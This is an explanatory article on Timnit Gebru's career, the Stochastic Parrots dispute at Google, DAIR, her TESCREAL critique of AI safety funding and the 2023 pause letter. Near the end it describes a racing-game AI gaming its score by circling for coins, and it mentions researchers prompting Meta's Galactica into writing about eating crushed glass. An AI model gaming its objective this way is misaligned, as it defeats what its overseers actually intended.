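# Timnit Gebru and DAIR's argument that AI safety reflects a narrow elite's priorities

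## From Google to DAIR: the events behind the argument

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) harms people who have little say in how it is made. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when a dispute over a research paper ended her time there. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and she has since become a prominent critic of AI safety. She argues that a small, wealthy, mostly white and male circle around Silicon Valley decides which dangers of AI count, and that its concern with human extinction hides harms that AI is already doing. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) lists her among that year's winners of its award, "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". Her book *Deep Unlearning* (2027) is due on 16 February 2027, so for now the evidence of her views comes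 from her papers, talks and interviews.

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at keeping AI systems, especially future powerful ones, from causing serious harm. Gebru often writes the phrase in quotation marks. AI ethics is research on harms from AI in use, such as discrimination, labour exploitation and surveillance. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It is a major funder of AI safety and one of Gebru's main targets. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral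 priority of our time.

Gebru and her opponents often conflate three questions: who works on AI safety, why those people hold their views, and whether the views are correct. A group's diversity doesn't determine whether its views are correct. Gebru's own history bears mostly on the first question, and it explains why she pays so much attention to who works in the field.

### Before Google

Gebru's doctoral work at Stanford was the kind of research she later criticised. She used software to identify 22 million cars in Google Street View photographs of 200 American cities, then used the cars to estimate facts about the people living nearby, such as household income and voting patterns. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) traces her doubts to a 2016 ProPublica report on COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend.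 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people, though the program's maker disputed the analysis. Gebru had used crime data in her own research, and she began to wonder whether it reflected biased policing.

In 2015 Gebru first attended Neural Information Processing Systems, the field's main conference, and afterwards drafted an article that she never published. TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) quotes a passage in which she worried about the "homogeneous, one-dimensional group of men" advancing the technology, not about "rogue machines taking over". At the 2016 conference she counted six other Black people among 8,500 attendees, all of whom she already knew. She then wrote in a Facebook post that she feared "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community" rather than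 machines taking over the world.

The tally was informal and she may have missed people, but ten times as many would still have been less than one per cent. The timing matters more than the exact number. She had her central idea four years before the quarrel with Google, so she did not invent it to explain her dismissal. In 2016, though, she was writing about AI researchers in general. She made the same complaint about the people who warn of extinction only later.

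Her practical response was Black in AI, a group that grew out of an email list she had started for Black researchers. MIT Technology Review, which interviewed her in December 2020, dates the group's founding to 2016. Its first workshop took place alongside the 2017 conference and combined technical talks by Black researchers with discussion of how to make the field more welcoming. Deborah Raji, a young programmer who had begun to feel that AI was not for her, changed her plane ticket to attend and left thinking she could work in the field. Jeff Dean and Samy Bengio, two senior researchers at Google, also came and suggested that Gebru consider joining them.

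By then she and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had measured one harm directly. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. They first examined two existing sets of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. So they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled the skin type of each face on a six-point scale, which the authors then divided into lighter and darker halves. The programs, as they stood in April and May 2017, made these errors:

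| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would have thought all three products were usable. Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poor photographs explained the gap, since the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and skin types varied widely, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women.

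The companies had not described their training photographs, so the two researchers could only suggest that the photographs included few faces like these. They tested gender labelling, which is a different task from identifying a person, and their figures apply to the products of 2017. According to TIME, IBM and Microsoft updated their data afterwards. Within those limits the result is strong. The researchers, one of whom had joined Microsoft by the time the paper appeared, found a large fault by asking a question that none of the three vendors had publicly answered. The study did not test whether the make-up of the vendors' own teams had caused the omission.

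### The paper on large language models

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to lead the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had founded it. Two years later, with the industry excited about large language models, she asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether Bender had written anything on the ethics of such systems. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) examined whether language models could be too big, reviewing earlier research rather than reporting new experiments.

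They began with the emissions and expense of training language models. Strubell and colleagues had estimated that training one translation model, with software searching automatically for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. Ordinary training emits far less. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, gives the paper's figure for BERT, Google's own language model, as 1,438 pounds, or about two-thirds of a tonne. The authors were mainly concerned with who bears the harm. People in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan suffer the effects of a warming climate, they argued, while nobody builds comparable models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. A tiny gain on a standard translation score could also take $150,000 of computing, which shuts most researchers out.

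The second step concerned the text the models learn from. Bender and colleagues traced how even a very large sample of the internet becomes less representative at each stage. Younger people and people in rich countries write more of what is online. OpenAI gathered the training text for its GPT-2 model by following links from the discussion site Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some groups off the large sites. Developers then filter the collected text. One widely used filter removed any page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them sexual, which also removed pages that gay and transgender people write for each other. The views of people who already dominate public discussion are therefore over-represented, and a model that learns from them can repeat and amplify their prejudices.

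Size also makes the text hard to check. The authors used the term "documentation debt" for what happens when a developer collects so much text without records that nobody can describe it afterward. They argued that without a description, people who are harmed cannot trace the harm to its source. They recommended budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting no more text than the budget would cover.

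"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from the last step of its argument. It describes a language model as a stochastic (probabilistic) parrot that joins sequences of words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning." Human readers are used to language from people who mean something by it, so they supply the meaning themselves and trust the text more than they should. The paper gives an example from machine translation, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. It argues that large models would make such text longer and more convincing, with no person answerable for its truth.

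All this describes the models of 2020. The paper's list starts with BERT and its relatives from 2019 and ends with GPT-3 and Google's Switch-C, which appeared in early 2021. The claim that such systems do not understand language was about programs that had learned only to predict text, and applying it to later ones requires new evidence. The points about whose writing companies collect, and whether anyone keeps a record of it, depend much less on how capable the models are. The authors did not discuss human extinction, although the organisers of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training later cited them.

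### The dispute with Google

Google's managers knew about the paper early. When Gebru told Dean, by then head of research, what she was drafting, he said he "would definitely learn from reading it". The authors submitted it to a conference on fairness in computing. On 19 November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Dean's division, called Gebru into a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Gebru had until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it.

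Kacholia did not say who objected. Bengio, by then Gebru's manager, received a document of criticisms with instructions to read it aloud to her but not hand it over. By Gebru's account and her notes from the time, the document called the paper casual in places and too bleak, and said that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. She wrote a six-page reply asking what changes would satisfy the reviewers. On 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had complied.

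The next day Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise, she would leave once she had made sure her team was stable. The second went to an internal list for women and their allies in Google Brain, the company's leading AI lab. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them. She described the order to retract as "silencing marginalized voices" and advised her colleagues to seek pressure on Google from outside the company.

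Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google would not meet the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of Gebru's message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned. They agree on most of the sequence, and neither word fits it perfectly. Gebru had offered to leave at a later date if Google did not meet her conditions, and Google accepted the offer but made it effective that day and added a complaint about her conduct. "Fired" seems the closer description, because she was still negotiating the terms of her departure.

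Dean gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks. He also wrote that the paper described the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised the problem of bias but left out recent work on reducing it.

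On timing, Gebru wrote in an email to colleagues that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing began and had heard nothing from them in two months except requests for updates. Dean acknowledged that someone at Google had approved the submission. On substance, she told MIT Technology Review that the paper had 128 citations and that the authors had sought comments from people who build language models and from people likely to disagree. The published version discusses ways to shrink models and save energy, though the authors may have added some of that after the dispute. Dean's complaint about efficiency was fair for a reviewer to make but, as other AI researchers pointed out, a weak reason to suppress a paper, because authors normally answer such complaints by adding references. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

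Google's reasons are less clear. Many of Gebru's supporters believed the company was censoring research that threatened a product, and Kahn notes how much money Google stood to make from language models. Simonite could not establish who made the decision, and heard another theory, that rival teams inside Google thought Gebru was intruding on their area of work. One later episode favours the first explanation. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's technology.

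By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised an investigation, and Dean eventually apologised for a lack of sensitivity. Mitchell had used a script to collect notes from her work email on incidents she thought discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, alleging that she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said the real cause was her complaints about race and gender. The paper came out in March with four names on it, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In the slides for a talk on the paper, Bender (2021) credits Margaret Mitchell under her own name, along with three collaborators who are missing from the published list.

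### DAIR and the case for independent research

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she lost her job at Google. It began with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and other philanthropists. The money came with few ties to Silicon Valley, but it was a tiny sum compared with what technology companies spend, and TIME expected it to pay for only a handful of studies.

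In Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), Gebru explained that people in much of the world cannot influence what technology companies build, although the products reach them. So DAIR would be "distributed", as its name indicates. Its researchers would live in different countries, with a focus on Africa and the African diaspora, and would be free to conclude that nobody should build a given system.

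One of DAIR's first projects used AI to study satellite images of South African townships, the areas to which the apartheid state confined Black residents, and trace how that segregation persists. Raesetje Sefala, the research fellow on the project, grew up in a township, and Gebru stressed to the Associated Press that Sefala was not an outsider "swooping in" to study other people. Sefala's team also worked on ways to show the results to the public. The project illustrates the approach Gebru favors, in which someone who knows a place from the inside chooses the question and uses AI as a tool to answer it.

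Gebru's time at Google did not turn her against companies employing ethics researchers, but she told MIT Technology Review that these researchers need legal protection when they report problems and that companies need outside oversight. She did not see universities as a refuge, since they take the companies' money and, she said, teach the same racist and sexist habits of thought. She thought the field needed a third source of support, so that a researcher's choice would no longer be, as she told Simonite, "Do I get paid by the DOD or by Google?" (the American defence department).

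Gebru's case is good evidence that a company can stop research it dislikes, but weaker evidence that companies always do. As Kahn points out, OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3 had a substantial section on bias and energy use, at a time when GPT-3 was the firm's only commercial product. But publishing that section was OpenAI's choice. After Gebru left Google, researchers there found that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Gebru wanted researchers who could publish without either company's permission, and she no longer believed that any employee could be sure of doing so.

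## Gebru's case: how money and ideas set the AI risk agenda

By 2022 Gebru was criticizing effective altruism in particular, not just the AI field as a whole. On 30 November that year, shortly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, she published an essay in WIRED, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Gebru thought reporters were missing the movement's effect on AI research.

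Gebru has since argued that a small group of similar people pays for AI safety work and does much of it. They fund institutes, student groups, prizes and companies. In her account, they see AGI as both the best and the worst thing that could happen, so they pay to build it first, in the name of safety, while the people harmed by current systems have no say in these decisions. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and someone could accept the first without accepting the rest.

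### The donors and what they paid for

Gebru described effective altruism as "overwhelmingly white male" and centred on Oxford and Silicon Valley. She named seven billionaires who had committed large sums to preventing an AGI catastrophe or bringing about a good AGI: Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin, Ben Delo, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Her evidence for including Thiel and Musk is weaker. Thiel spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2013 and Musk at one in 2015, and Musk later called longtermism a "close match for my philosophy".

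Gebru gave specific examples of what the money bought. The movement's career service, 80,000 Hours, put technical AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its recommended careers. Grants for "community building" paid for recruitment at leading universities, and student chapters wrote and taught AI safety courses at universities such as Stanford. Bankman-Fried's charity sponsored a safety workshop at the field's main conference, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, a sum Gebru had not seen in any academic discipline. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote. That is surely true of every foundation, including the ones that fund DAIR, so her complaint has to be about how much money there was and how few people controlled it.

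Someone reposted the essay on an effective altruist forum, where it drew a handful of replies. One reader wanted a database of "misinformation" about the movement. Another advised against it, since careful people would ignore "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces", but conceded in the same comment that effective altruism is "in some ways essentially an elite movement", which is most of the first step in Gebru's argument. A third reader took her more seriously, agreeing that present systems harm marginalised communities. But this reader thought Gebru was wrong to infer that safety research serves AI investors' financial interests just because they helped pay for it, and suggested that the best way to refute her was to work on the harms she cared about, such as the exploitation of data workers and the carbon emissions from training. The objection to her inference is a good one, because donors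 can decide which questions researchers ask without deciding the answers, and Gebru's essay has little evidence about the answers.

Effective altruists also point out that their movement began with global poverty and that its donors still pay for malaria nets and similar programmes in poor countries. Gebru's essay leaves this out. Their reply is a fair answer to the claim that effective altruists care only about the far future, but it doesn't answer her narrower charge, because a donor can buy malaria nets and still have too much influence over AI research.

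### The greatest hope and the greatest danger

Gebru disliked these ideas well before she wrote about them in public. In a 2023 Truthdig conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled her anger when OpenAI announced its founding in 2015. She said she had written "a whole letter just to myself" about what she saw as "Saviorism" by a very homogeneous group. Her recollection is the only evidence of the letter. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she also recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than about climate change. She said he replied that climate change would not kill every human and AI could.

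To a longtermist, the difference between killing most people and killing everyone matters enormously. Torres, who belonged to that movement for years before turning against it, explained why to the Truthdig audience. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 future people, most of them digital minds. If a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion trillion, or 10^-24, it saves 10^34 future lives in expectation. No programme for the living could match that, even one that saved all of the about 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty. By this reasoning, AGI matters more than anything else because it could create that future or prevent it.

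Gebru called this a "secular religion" that suits billionaires. She said that, by its logic, a man like Musk should put his intellect and money into saving humanity, and racial discrimination in his factory is a small concern by comparison.

But a person can put AI first without any of this arithmetic. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to Gebru and Torres's later paper, reports their finding that some leading figures put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20 per cent or more. If such a catastrophe killed everyone now alive, a 16 per cent chance of it would mean an expected toll of about 1.3 billion people, even without counting future generations. The probability therefore matters most, and Gebru says less about it than about motive. She told Duran that the billionaires' coded message is that "we, the good guys,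 the vanguards of humanity" will bring utopia if we control AGI, and that anyone else will bring the apocalypse. When journalists ask how she knows that "magical machine gods" don't exist, she replies that she is the wrong person to ask. That reply puts the burden of proof on people who are sure such a system is coming, but it works less well against someone who thinks there is a one-in-six chance of disaster.

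### The seven movements

Gebru and Torres made the fullest version of the case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Gebru had already presented some of the findings in a 2023 talk, "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI". On its page about the work, DAIR asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates people to build it. Gebru and Torres looked for the answer in the writings of the people involved, press investigations of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. They kept finding the same few names attached to different movements. Torres says they coined the acronym because listing every affiliation each time had made the paper unmanageable.

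| Movement | Central idea | People and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to remake their bodies and minds and become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay; Bostrom and David Pearce's World Transhumanist Association, 1998 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More's Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself in a runaway loop and transform history | Ray Kurzweil, who expects this in 2045 |
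| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans and sentient machines will spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; many members concluded that AI matters most | Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Donors and workers should calculate how to do the most good | William MacAskill and Toby Ord's Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
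| Longtermism | The far future should weigh heavily, or even decisively, in present choices | Bostrom, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves; the word dates from 2017 |

Bostrom is the best example in Gebru's case. He took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded a transhumanist association, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky was an Extropian and a Singularitarian before he founded LessWrong. Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's research institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

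The line to eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by controlling heredity, starts with Francis Galton, who coined the word in 1883. The paper divides the history of eugenics into two waves, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In the first, eugenicists tried to control who had children. From 1909 until 1979, California forcibly sterilised people whom officials judged unfit. In the second, which began late in the twentieth century, genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation, which supporters presented as a personal choice. Huxley, who links the two waves, gave transhumanism its name in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

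The paper then connects these ideas to AGI through Goertzel. In 2007 he and a colleague edited the first book on the subject, and he wrote that he wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to him, later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Gebru told Truthdig that she had expected a roundabout connection to eugenics and was surprised and saddened to find such a direct one.

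The link through Huxley is well documented, but it proves less than Gebru argues. Galton also worked out the statistical idea of regression, and nobody rejects regression on that account. The evidence of recent attitudes is more damaging. It includes messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, prominent longtermists' approving citations of Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ, and a former effective altruist's account of an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100. These are serious findings about particular people, but they come from leaders and archives, so they can't show how common such views are among people who work on AI safety.

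### Is it one movement?

Some of the critics are themselves left-wing transhumanists. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, discussed what is wrong with the acronym TESCREAL in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They had earlier argued in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" that Gebru and Torres join philosophies that contradict one another and then argue from association. Hughes has some evidence that transhumanists differ politically. In *Left Transhumanism* he recalls surveying the World Transhumanist Association's members when he was its secretary general and finding that about 40 per cent were on the left and about 20 per cent libertarian. He adds that the movement has changed a great deal since, partly because of billionaires' money, which is a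 considerable concession to Gebru.

Ozy Brennan, who is closer to effective altruism, makes a similar complaint in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan asks whether readers learn anything from the label about the people building AI, and objects that Gebru and Torres treat a loose set of views as a single creed. Brennan also accuses Torres of taking philosophers' thought experiments out of context. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a scholarly study of how people talk about AGI, warns more mildly that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

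Gebru and Torres have answered some of these objections. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, as Jaiswal notes, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build it. Gebru told Truthdig that she and Torres chose one acronym because the members "all go to the same conferences" and take part in each other's movements. The most obvious contradiction is between people who want to speed AI up and people who expect it to kill everyone. Torres said both camps imagine the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to destroy humanity first.

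That last answer is weaker than it looks, because two people who want the same thing but disagree about whether AI will kill them will fund different work and support different laws. The paper's case for the overlap itself is stronger. Most of the labels fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and a historian would find it useful to have a word for the circle around them.

Gebru's use of the word is harder to justify for people at the edge of that circle. In May 2023 People of Color in Tech (2023) quoted her as saying that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, had "decided to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle". Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited Bostrom, but citing Bostrom on one subject doesn't commit Bengio to his views on others. In her conversation with Torres, Gebru said that Bengio "was not in that bundle" before he changed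 his mind about the danger. She blamed the change on his talking to Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Bengio may instead have found the argument convincing, and her account gives no way to tell which explanation is right.

### Did safety money start the race?

The claim of Gebru's that should most trouble AI safety's supporters is that their own side paid for the race they fear. In *TESCREAL*, Torres restates it as a historical claim that the race to build AGI emerged from this movement. The early record partly supports this.

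DeepMind came first. According to Globaia's summary of the paper, its co-founder Demis Hassabis won Thiel's investment at Thiel's California mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected AI to overtake humanity. Musk and Tallinn also invested, and Google bought the company in 2014. The next year, Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist grant-maker, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a safety company. Bankman-Fried's companies provided $500 million of the $704 million Anthropic raised early on, and Tallinn and Moskovitz also backed it.

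Gebru is plainly right about Anthropic, since one effective altruist supplied about 71 per cent of that money. OpenAI is a less clear case. Musk and Thiel had both spoken at the movement's conferences, but that doesn't make their pledges effective altruist money. Open Philanthropy's grant came two years after the founding and equalled 3 per cent of the original pledge. Microsoft's investment had reached a reported $10 billion by 2023, more than 300 times the grant.

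Gebru sees a cycle in this history, in which rich men panic about a company they don't control and found another one. She sometimes makes the events fit this cycle more neatly than they did. She told the Truthdig audience that Musk announced his company xAI the day after signing the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. According to her own paper, he founded it three months after signing.

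It is hard to say how much the early money changed events. Before Anthropic existed, Google was already using its own revenue to train large language models, including BERT, which Gebru and her co-authors criticised. Some company would probably have joined the race without safety-minded donors, though perhaps later and with less talk of saving the world. Ordinary investors have since taken over the funding. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The early $704 million is less than 1 per cent of that.

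Two weeks before the listing, Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger of AI because they were about to sell shares and wanted defence contracts. She added that "now they're using it as an excuse not to IPO". If talk of danger serves a company whether or not it lists, neither outcome can count against her explanation.

Gebru also has to account for people who warn about AGI and oppose the companies building it. Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a hostile commentary on her version of this history, accuses her of lying when she describes men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. "Lying" is unfair, since Bostrom has argued both that AGI would probably bring doom if it didn't share human values and that people should still build AGI that does share them. Yudkowsky is a better example for her critics, because he thinks doom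 from AGI is close to certain and has endorsed military strikes on rogue data centres, if necessary, to stop it.

The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes the main charge, that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Tegmark signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want faster AI development. Gebru has made a similar charge since 2022. The Center has received $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy, so effective altruist money has gone both to the companies and to an organisation that attacks one of them. Gebru could reply that the Center's director was advising xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, when she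 and Torres wrote their paper. Even so, the people and groups associated with "AI safety" are no longer all on one side of the race, and may never have been.

### Tools with a defined job

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives or intellectual ancestry. Engineers test a product against a specification, such as a bridge's maximum load. Buolamwini and Gebru could count the errors that face-labelling programs made for each group of people because each program had one task and two possible answers. A system that can supposedly do anything has no such specification. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", and nobody can write a complete set of tests for that. Gebru and Torres conclude that such a system is unsafe by design.

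Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in November 2022 to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems, write scientific code "and more". Researchers soon got it to write articles on the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. The training data raise the same problem. Developers trained popular image generators on LAION-5B, a set of five billion images that nobody had properly checked. Its distributors took it down in December 2023 after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in it.

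General-purpose models have become far more capable since then, but that doesn't refute the argument, because a more capable model has more possible uses to test. A better objection is that incomplete tests can still be useful. A company can check a general model for particular dangers and restrict what customers do with it. People also accept other products without a fixed purpose, such as the personal computer. An untested use matters more when it could do more harm. Gebru is close to the people she criticises on this point, since many AI safety researchers worry about powerful general systems because nobody can test them in every situation they might encounter.

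She disagrees with them about whose harm comes first. In 2023, as Globaia recounts, TIME reported that Kenyan workers had earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. They were doing safety work but had no say in what OpenAI built. The race can also hurt small competitors. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although research published in 2023 found that the large models did badly in those languages. One company's experience can't show how often this happens, but it shows how publicity about general systems can deprive a specialized one of funding.

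Gebru's preferred example of the alternative is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech and language technology to help revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. It licenses its data according to kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, so that anything made from the recordings benefits Māori first. In her WIRED essay, Gebru contrasted Te Hiku with Stability AI, which collected artists' work without consent to train its image generator. Te Hiku's technology has a defined purpose, and the people who supplied the data can judge how well it works.

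The example shows that a community can build useful AI on its own terms, but not that small tools could do everything people now use general models for. Te Hiku's restraint also doesn't slow OpenAI or Google. But if those companies followed Gebru's advice and built only systems with a defined purpose, they wouldn't build the AGI that Yudkowsky fears.

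## The 2023 pause letter: are warnings of extinction hype and distraction?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs would write shared safety rules with independent experts, who would also check that developers followed them. The letter also asked for more lasting measures, including new regulators, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

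A footnote to the letter's opening sentence cites twelve works in support, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru and their colleagues, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The letter came from a leading organisation in the kind of AI safety that Gebru had attacked in WIRED four months earlier.

Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures within a week, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the philosopher Seth Lazar. A few were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports false entries for Meta's chief AI scientist and Xi Jinping, and says the institute then began verifying names. It also says Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

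### The reply from the paper's authors

Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the letter on 31 March, in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them endorsing watermarks, which they said they had proposed in 2021.

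Their first objection was to longtermism. They weren't surprised that an institute they considered longtermist had written such a letter, but they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed it. *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* (Coldewey, 2023) quotes them as calling longtermism "a dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI systems already do. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

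The letter contains no argument about trillions of future people. Its questions cover propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and its examples of technologies that society has halted include eugenics and the genetic modification of human embryos. Those are odd examples for an organisation supposedly working towards enhanced posthumans. The four authors may have been right about the institute's philosophy, but a reader could reject longtermism and still support the pause.

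Their second objection was that phrases in the letter such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and encourage the misplaced trust they had warned about in their 2021 paper. Such phrases also shift blame from the builders to the systems. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. One example is the letter's question about whether we should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". Machines can do that only after a company has built and released them, but the question doesn't mention companies. The letter did include a call for legal liability, though, so it didn't omit accountability altogether.

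The four wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when media is synthetic, and accept liability for what their products generate. They also wanted regulators to prevent exploitative labour practices. The pause letter also calls for liability, but it doesn't mention the pay or treatment of people who label data, an omission that Émile Torres criticised in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Nor does it call for companies to reveal what they trained on. In the DAIR statement, the four don't ask anyone to stop training larger models. They deny that the race is inevitable and call it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

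Mitchell also complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT4", and she called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher in the same footnote, was unhappy for a different reason. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if no AI reaches human-level intelligence. If so, fixing present harms is one way to reduce existential risk, and the two camps have less to disagree about.

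### The case for worrying about both

The Future of Life Institute had already explained that its fear didn't depend on machines having feelings or bad intentions. The danger, it wrote, comes from a system's competence, "not from how it feels, but what it does". A programmer who tells a racing game's AI to maximise its score may find it driving in circles to collect coins, because the score was only a rough stand-in for winning. The institute fears the same mistake in a far more powerful system. This is a good answer to the complaint about imaginary minds, but it doesn't settle who is responsible, because people still choose the objective and decide to release the system.

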